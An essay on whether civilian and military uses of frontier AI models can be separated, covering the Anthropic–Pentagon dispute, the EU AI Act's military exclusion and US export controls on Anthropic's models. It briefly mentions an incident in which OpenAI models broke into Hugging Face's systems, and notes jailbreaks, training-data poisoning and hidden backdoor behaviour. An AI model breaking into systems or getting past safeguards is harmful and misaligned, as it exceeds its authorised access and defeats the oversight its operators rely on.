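# Can a civilian–military line hold for dual-use frontier AI models?

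## Can the civilian and military uses of one model be kept apart?

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Frontier models are the foundation models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They are dual-use in the export-law sense, meaning that the same model serves civilian and military purposes. A model that drafts a company's letters can also summarise reports for an intelligence analyst without modification.

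Laws on AI often treat civilian and military uses differently. For example, the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Such an exemption only makes sense if someone can tell civilian from military, and that depends a good deal on what is being classified.

### One model, many users

Training starts with pre-training, a long and expensive stage in which the model might, for example, learn to predict the next word across vast datasets that include much of the internet. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model and change it. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset to make it better at a particular task. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives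 the example of a model that can recognise objects after pre-training and might, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, identify the movements of an adversary's missiles.

Most people use the model through hosted access, where the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company and users send requests over the internet. A government may instead get its own version, fine-tuned for its purposes and running on systems that the developer cannot see into. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download such an open-weight model and do what they like with it.

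A system is the product around a model: the interface, the data feeds, the security controls, and in an army perhaps a connection to sensors or weapons. A use is what a particular person does with the system on a particular occasion. A legislator could draw a line at the model, the system or the use. The model is the worst place for it, because nothing in a file of numbers marks it as civilian or military. A system gives an inspector more to examine. Most people care most about uses, but only someone who can observe them can police them. Hickey thinks a system is civilian or military depending on who is using it.

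### Terms, refusals and separate versions

The easiest way to exclude some or all military uses is to prohibit them in the terms of service. On an ordinary hosted service, the provider can look for violations and cut off the customer. In a military deployment, it can lose that ability. The best public evidence comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance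 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and no direct view of what the department was doing, so only the department could tell whether it was complying.

A developer can train refusals into a model or run filters alongside it. Neither depends on a promise, but both depend on guessing a user's purpose from the words of a request, and this goes wrong in both directions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Meanwhile, people with worse intentions write "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the refusals. Hickey thinks refusals still make harmful outputs much less likely on a hosted model. With open weights, refusals are almost useless as a barrier because a user can train them away.

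A separate government version keeps customers apart more effectively. Claude Gov has its own rules and monitoring tool. The tool scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, so the government controls which models it adopts. But separating customers does not stop the department from using the same version for both routine paperwork and planning a raid, and the next version still has to come from a commercial developer's training run.

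The remaining option is for a military to build its own models from scratch. A defence ministry could enforce this separation completely, but the main obstacle is that adapting a civilian model is cheaper. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list two language-model systems at the demonstration stage: Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. Both started from Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta published. Once a model's weights are public, the publisher can invoke its licence but cannot disable the copies others hold.

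### Telling the uses apart from outside

In July 2024 Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, wrote about a related problem, whether one *state* can tell what another is doing with its models. The dilemma in the paper's title is that foundation models raise both civilian productivity and military capability. Every state will want them throughout its economy, and its rivals will have to guess what they are for. Hickey borrows the term "distinguishability" for how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use, and looks for it in four places.

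Tracking the inputs to AI development does little to separate civilian from military uses. Algorithms are secret, and model weights fit into files small enough to move unnoticed. Computing power is somewhat easier to track, because the most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML can make. But finding the chips doesn't reveal their purpose, since chips that run climate models can also run military simulations. The data used in fine-tuning would reveal more, but only if a state let outsiders inspect it.

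Capabilities get harder to classify as civilian or military as models become more general. Long-term planning, for example, is useful to both an army general and a supermarket's head of logistics. Militaries also test in secret, so a rival may not know what a model can do.

Use cases are more promising, at least where hardware is involved. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported the deployment of Aegis, an American missile defence system, near Russia in 2009 because it would have done little against Russian missiles. The system's narrow capabilities signalled whose missiles it was meant to stop. Software that generalises from one kind of missile to another would weaken that signal, although hitting more distant targets would probably require new hardware too.

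The last factor is deployment, for which Hickey offers a rough measure. Suppose an advance raises civilian capability by *x* percent and military capability by *y* percent. If *y*/*x* is close to 1, capability in the two sectors rises together and an outsider has little hope of separating them. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low and the military's integration of foundation models to be "very limited".

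The judgement "very limited" is no longer tenable. Judge Lin's order records a July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate Anthropic's AI across the department. In an April 2026 order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote that in 2024, the year of Hickey's paper, the department began using Claude in connection with various military operations. Neither order gives a value for *y*/*x*, which nobody seems to have measured.

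There is an economic reason to expect the ratio to rise. Pre-training is a huge fixed cost that civilian customers are already paying for, and fine-tuning takes far less data, so converting the model to military use is cheap. Hickey adds that fielding the model brings further costs, because a military still has to test it, connect it to its hardware, make it work with old defence systems and retrain staff. Those costs slow conversion, which makes it easier for a rival to notice.

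Hickey's remedy draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the US–Soviet agreement on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which lapsed in 2019. The treaty worked because both sides thought these weapons destabilising and each could recognise the other's. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the destruction. The comparison is meant to show that states can agree to mutual limits wherever they can observe what is being limited. Hickey admits that an inspector would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because software is easy to swap, and therefore prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. Hickey also proposes agreed red lines, sharing the results of safety tests, and using AI to search satellite and sensor data for treaty violations.

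The analogy may prove less than Hickey wants. Intermediate-range missiles had no commercial use, so the treaty's inspectors only had to distinguish some weapons from others and never faced the dual-use problem. The comparison offers decent support for drawing lines around hardware, but almost no support for drawing one through a general-purpose model.

### The argument for insulation

A few months later, by contrast, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) criticized policymakers in *Mind the Gap* for focusing on the chance that AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon while overlooking the uses militaries already wanted it for, such as intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

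Their first worry is personal data. Developers train commercial models on information about ordinary people that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Advertisers and intelligence services both value such data. Either the home side or an adversary could use a model trained on it to turn commercial data into a target list. Keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection, because attackers can extract some training data by querying a model and studying its answers. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data can expose that data to reconstruction.

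This part of the paper gives little evidence about foundation models in war. The paper's lethal examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, which Khlaaf and colleagues themselves say are not foundation models. When they discuss foundation models on the battlefield, they mostly cite proposals and sales pitches.

The security argument for separation is stronger. Anyone who can plant text on the web can try to poison a training set. The workers who rate a model's answers during training could skew it, carelessly or on purpose, and a model might carry hidden behaviour that only appears later. Militaries normally manage such risks through traceability, which means keeping a record of where every component came from, but nobody can produce that record for a model trained on the open internet. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information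 officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models.

Building a separate model for the military would fix the supply chain problem. But the model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe its outputs could still extract data from it.

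Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that the gap between civilian and military AI is "unusually small" and try to regulate at a different point. They would apply special oversight to a military system if it needs machine learning to function, with the risks that brings (such as misidentifying targets or drifting after deployment), and if that machine learning contributes to targeting or to advice on lethal force, whether or not a human signs off. Because the test depends on what a system does, it would cover a chatbot that advises a commander even if the underlying model came from a civilian laboratory. The test is a good way to find dangerous systems, but it would leave out much plainly military activity, such as supply and routine administration, so it can't supply the boundary for a law that exempts everything military.

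They also worry that military use could make civilian systems targets. Under the Geneva Conventions' Protocol I, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and nobody has settled what that means for a data centre or a model that serves both civilian and military users. They advise companies and universities to disclose military funding and to separate civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and money. Anthropic had done a little of this with Claude Gov, but it relied mostly on a contract.

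### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department wanted a new term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits largely by describing what the product could and could not do. He said Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law offered less protection than it seemed to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied at a meeting on February 24, 2026 that other vendors had never raised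 such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it still refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, on the ground that the company was essential to national security.

The department made its fullest case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that terms stricter than the law gave a company a veto over operations, and that a company that trains the model might alter or disable it during a war. He later said that Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According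 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this incident to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Despite all its rhetoric, the department has a serious point. Elected governments, not software vendors, answer for how armies fight, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask what a supplier means by "autonomous". Anthropic's best reply is that it never claimed to make military decisions. It declined to sell its product for two jobs that it thought the product would do badly or dangerously, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's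 needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic refused the new term on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the case went to two courts. The government's conduct was inconsistent. On March 4 Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing that "I think we are very close here". By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and in June the government issued an export order on the company's models.

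Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The case involved section 3252 of the military procurement code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, which do not include arguing openly over a contract. She also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

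Michael's memorandum had warned of hidden biases and backdoors, which is close to what Khlaaf and colleagues feared in 2024. If the worry is sound, it applies to every commercial model, including whichever one replaces Claude. The finding that Anthropic can't access a deployed model cleared it of being a saboteur, but it also shows how weak the company's line was, because without access Anthropic can't stop a forbidden use either.

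On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose wording is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, read the act to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority answered the point that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. The majority said it did not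 dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

On this reasoning, shaping a model through training can count as manipulation, so a refusal that a developer trains in for good reasons looks as legally exposed as a contract clause, perhaps more so. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic to avoid examining every possible use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors, so in its view the law did not require him to sort the uses one by one.

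Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that because the statute puts "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", it should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and being officially labeled a national security threat.

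In early March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products off all military systems within 180 days, leaving other suppliers to take over the classified work that Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance had let it support. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Outsiders have little means of checking whether he was right, for the same reason that Anthropic could not check whether its own limits were being followed.

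On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

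## What does the EU AI Act do with a model that serves both?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems, with stricter rules for riskier ones. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's nearest term for foundation models. The Act's military exclusion is written for systems, which causes most of the difficulty with a model that has both civilian and military uses.

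### What the exclusion covers

The third paragraph of *Article 2* excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them, "with or without modification", "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's definitions are reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. Putting it into service means supplying it to its first user or starting to use a system of one's own.

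The words "where and in so far" make the military exclusion partial. A company can sell a translation tool to the public under the Act while an army uses the same tool outside it, so the sale and the use must be assessed separately. Because of the word "exclusively", a single civilian purpose alongside the military ones brings the sale back under the Act. "With or without modification" means that an army's own use of a civilian product falls outside the Act even if the army hasn't altered the product.

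The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity". It can cover a private contractor that runs an intelligence system for a state, but a defence ministry is not exempt merely for being one. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than its operator.

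The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 24, part of the preamble, which guides courts but creates no duties of its own. For national security, they cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes it the sole responsibility of the member states. For defence, they cited the same article, the treaty's chapter on defence policy, and public international law, which they called the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. These reasons mostly concern who should regulate military AI, and they don't depend on anyone being able to tell a military model from a civilian one.

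Recital 24 also deals with systems that cross the line:

- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company must comply.
- If an army takes up a civilian system, its military use stays outside the Act.
- If someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies and that user must make sure the system complies.

The Act treats policing as a civilian purpose. The European Commission gives remote face recognition offered by a company for both law enforcement and national security as an example of a "dual use" system. The term is broader here than in export control. The Act also covers the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex.

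The rule for systems is fairly coherent. The Act applies unless a system's purpose is purely military or a matter of national security. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents, which gives the provider a lot of influence over whether the Act applies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit that influence in a related setting. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not keep it out of the high-risk category. The draft's general principles do not mention the military exclusion, but by the same reasoning, a "defence only" label would not exempt a product that the company markets to everyone.

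The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The missing word

The military exclusion in Article 2 mentions only AI systems, even though the drafters wrote "AI systems or AI models" in two other exclusions in that article, both about research.

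Model providers have duties of their own under the Act, which begin when they place a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm), inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August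 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

These duties apply to a model already on the civilian market even if it also has a military customer. Adapting the model rarely changes this. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it only has to document its changes. A contractor that adapts a commercial model for an army, as Scale AI did with Defense Llama, would almost never use that much compute.

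The hard case is a general-purpose model that a company supplies only to a defence ministry. The Act's wording gives good reason to think the model rules apply. The exclusion doesn't mention models, and selling one to a ministry is a supply in the course of business. The definition of a general-purpose model applies regardless of how the provider places it on the market, so selling to a single, secretive customer makes no obvious difference.

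The opposing argument relies on the first sentence of the same paragraph, under which no part of the Act, including the model rules, affects the member states' powers over national security. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system from the Act while the AI Office demanded documents about the model inside it. Some duties are a poor fit, since a ministry would hardly want its supplier to publish a summary of the training data. And a classified contract may not put anything on a "market". But the sentence about state powers mentions only national security, not defence in general, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a state cannot avoid EU law just by acting in the name of national security.

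The closest scholarship concerns models that companies use only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for the research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering these models. The obvious objection is that the Act applies to systems when a provider markets them or puts them into service, but to models only when a provider markets them. Pistillo replies first that a company's use of a model in its own business might count as commercial supply, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between marketing something and putting it into service. The better reply is that companies usually build their in-house models into systems. Pistillo argues that, under Recital 97, a model counts as marketed once the company puts such a system into service.

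The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that an unreleased research model played the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warned companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house. The European Commission already considers that using a model in-house can count as placing it on the market, if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

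Pistillo was not writing about defence, so this applies only by analogy, and it gives each side some support. A model sold to a ministry has left the company and earned it money, so it is easier to describe as placed on the market than a model used only inside the company. But Pistillo's better argument is hard to apply here, because the system put into service is a military one outside the Act, and it is doubtful that putting it into service can trigger the Act's rules on models.

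The Act's wording seems to favor covering the model, but the purpose of the exclusion seems to favor leaving it out, and no court has ruled. A ministry could avoid the problem by training a model for its own use, since it would not then be supplying it to anyone in the course of business.

### One model in four places

Suppose a European company trains a model above the systemic-risk threshold and offers it through its own public chatbot. The company is the provider of both the model and the system. It has all the model duties above, and it must also tell people that they are talking to a machine and avoid the banned practices. From December 2027 it may also have high-risk duties if it markets the chatbot as suitable for every purpose, at least under the Commission's draft. A business that uses the chatbot has duties as a "deployer", but a person chatting at home has none.

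Next, the defence ministry buys an office assistant built on the same model. This is the least alarming of the military deployments, but the hardest to classify. If the assistant is the ordinary commercial product, the company's duties stay the same. Whether the Act covers the ministry's use is less clear. Drafting a mobilisation plan is a defence purpose, but a letter about the canteen contract might serve one only in the sense that all of a defence ministry's work does. The distinction hardly matters for letters, because the Act imposes few duties on anyone who drafts them. It would matter if the ministry used the assistant to screen applicants for civilian jobs, which is a high-risk use. The ministry would then have a deployer's duties unless recruiting civilian staff counts as a defence purpose. If the company instead built a version only for the ministry, the company's duties would also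 be uncertain, because a single non-defence purpose would bring that version under the Act.

The classified targeting aid is an easier case. A contractor builds it on the model and sells it only to the ministry, so the system falls outside the Act and neither the contractor nor the ministry has duties under the Act for it. The model's developer still has all its duties because the model is on the civilian market, but it is uncertain how far they extend to the excluded system. The developer must inform companies that build systems on its model, and it is unclear whether the maker of an excluded system counts as one of them. The developer must also report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes a malfunction of an AI system that leads to someone's death, which on a literal reading would cover a fatal strike on the wrong house, though the legislators probably did not intend developers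 to report such strikes to the EU. The developer might also never learn of the strike. Anthropic, for example, had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

Finally, the contractor sells a military surveillance system built on the model to the police. The Act now applies. Its bans take effect at once, including the one on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality, and the high-risk duties follow in December 2027 if the police use is on the high-risk list. It is less clear who is responsible for compliance. Recital 24 makes it whoever uses a military system for a new purpose, which would be the police, but selling a system for law enforcement would normally make the contractor a provider. The police sale probably counts as placing the system on the market, which means its first supply, because the earlier sale to the army fell outside the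 Act. If the police repurpose the system themselves, they may take on a provider's duties, because the Act gives those duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

### Too wide, or too late?

The Act's exclusion may be broader than EU law allows. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou raises this objection in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), citing the case law of the Court of Justice, which interprets security exceptions strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself. Once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. The Act's exclusion covers private companies too, so Vogiatzoglou thinks it arguably conflicts with the case law, which would take precedence.

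That may go too far, because the 2020 case was about telecoms companies that states had compelled to retain their customers' data. A contractor that chooses to sell software to an army is in a different position. A legislature can also decline to regulate something without breaching the treaties. The case law is more useful as a guide to interpretation. A court that reads security exceptions strictly would probably take "exclusively" literally, and might refuse to extend a clause that mentions only systems to models.

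Vogiatzoglou argues more convincingly that a developer cannot apply the court's distinction between national security and public security when it puts a product on sale, because the same tool may serve both. The court defines a threat to national security as serious and present or foreseeable, while public security covers general and permanent risks. Vogiatzoglou concludes that companies selling for both purposes will have to build at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. But under Recital 24 a company can sell one compliant version to everybody, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that a version built only to avoid the Act would be profitable. Data protection law would also still apply when a security agency's system relies on personal data that companies collected.

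Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), have also heavily criticised the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou reports that they fear governments will invoke national security for purposes such as border management, which is easier because member states have no common definition of national security.

In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a military system when it turns civilian is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data, trained the models or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that a system trained on classified or biased military data may never meet civilian standards. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University says that the Act does not explicitly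 address dual-use systems, which is true of the article itself but not of the recital.

The timing objection is strong when a contractor built the system from scratch in secret, but weaker when the contractor built it on a commercial model, because that model's developer has had to keep records from the start. Those records would not cover the contractor's fine-tuning on military data, though, which may be what a regulator wants to see.

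There is less evidence that military systems are moving into civilian life in Europe. Besliu describes two European Defence Fund projects: FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for settings where data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on handling cyber incidents in military networks. Both involve companies that also develop dual-use products, but Besliu does not show that anything from either project has reached a civilian customer. Slijper's main example shows movement in the other direction, with security agencies adopting face recognition from two commercial companies, Clearview AI and Corsight.

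Defenders of the exclusion reply that military AI has its own rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. He also pointed out that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. The legislators relied on international law, which governs the use of force, but the laws of war contain few rules for an office assistant or for peacetime surveillance. Procurement standards could fill that gap, but the ministry that sets them is also the customer and can relax them. Gambula accepts that the EU cannot oversee defence AI centrally, because each member state keeps the final decision.

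The defenders' best point is that a developer must still test, secure and document a commercial model after an army adopts it, because the exclusion depends on how the model is used. Military users benefit from that work without coming under the Act.

### When civilian rules reach the military

The same overlap may also threaten armed forces. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) argued that armed forces are wrong to think exemptions will insulate them from civilian regulation. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper. Cheverton describes three ways civilian rules could affect defence.

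Regulation could affect military AI through the market. Rules for general-purpose AI could change which tools are on sale, even if military uses are exempt, and antitrust law could break up a supplier. Regulation could also affect what data developers can get and which problems skilled engineers want to work on.

The second route is through the courts. The law of armed conflict covers military operations, but judges interpreting civilian law could restrict the use of AI in domestic counterterrorism or hold a defence body liable for harm outside those operations.

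Someone in the supply chain has to pay for complicated compliance and for meeting technical standards that differ between countries. A register of AI models could also be a security risk if an adversary got into it, even if it listed only the commercial models that military tools depend on.

Cheverton presents these as possibilities and does not measure any of them. The paper also advises defence bodies to adopt civilian standards and safety tools where they can, because that saves money, so some of the spillover is welcome. The market route is the most concrete one in Europe now that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. If it did, a European army that relied on the commercial version could lose it too. The obvious solution would be for the developer to supply the model only to the defence ministry, but it is unclear whether the Act allows this without the developer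 meeting the same duties.

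## Do export controls regulate civilian models in practice?

The AI Act covers a product unless its purpose is purely military or a matter of national security. Export officials, by contrast, restrict some ordinary commercial goods because they assume such goods can end up serving a foreign army. If they apply the same reasoning to a commercial chatbot, they can take it off the market without showing that any army uses it.

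### Lists and end uses

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations, mainly through list controls and end-use controls. A list control applies to a category of goods that BIS has put on its control list, such as advanced AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send those goods to certain countries, even if the buyer is a civilian business such as a bank. An end-use control depends on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do, so it can cover an ordinary laptop if the exporter knows it is going to a hostile intelligence service.

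BIS can also trigger an end-use control itself by privately notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

AI fits the premise behind both tools. In a rule on chip exports to data centres, BIS called AI "a quintessential dual-use technology" and then described how it could help schools and patients.

The first attempt to put models on the export control list came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but not on open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but at first it only stopped enforcing it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final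 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed the entry for model weights on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

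Two weeks later, Lutnick partly eased the order. His letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model for general use, stayed under the order. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but did not say what that involved. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

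The department went further around the end of June, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, but accounts differ on how far. In early July the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre, a government office, listed the order as revoked in its *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026), while S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial.

The order's legal basis fit its scope poorly. Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to every foreign person, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. To keep Fable from users such as Russian military intelligence, the order on its face also barred a nurse in Norway from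 using it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision is less tied to particular countries, but Congress attached a process to it that includes review by other agencies and public notice.

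The government still had a serious reason to worry. By public accounts, the models could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, which any intelligence service would want. Mayer Brown, which is otherwise critical, accepts that the finding of a military-intelligence risk had a factual basis in the public record. But it calls the step from that finding to a worldwide licence requirement unprecedented.

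### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When a British student in Boston asks Fable a question, the answer might count as a "deemed export" under American export law. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who hands the student a controlled chip design has legally exported it to Britain. The order assumed that Anthropic also makes an export when its servers answer a foreign person's prompt.

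The Harvard essay argues that it does not, because the student sees only the answer, never the weights, architecture or code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one either. Mayer Brown adds three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website in June. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

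The same objection applies to a user in Oslo. The order also covered sending the models out of the country, but when that user queries a model, only the answer goes abroad.

The government's best reply is based on distillation. A rival laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, acquiring some of the capability without obtaining the weights. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. If a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, the government can argue that providing access to the model releases the technology.

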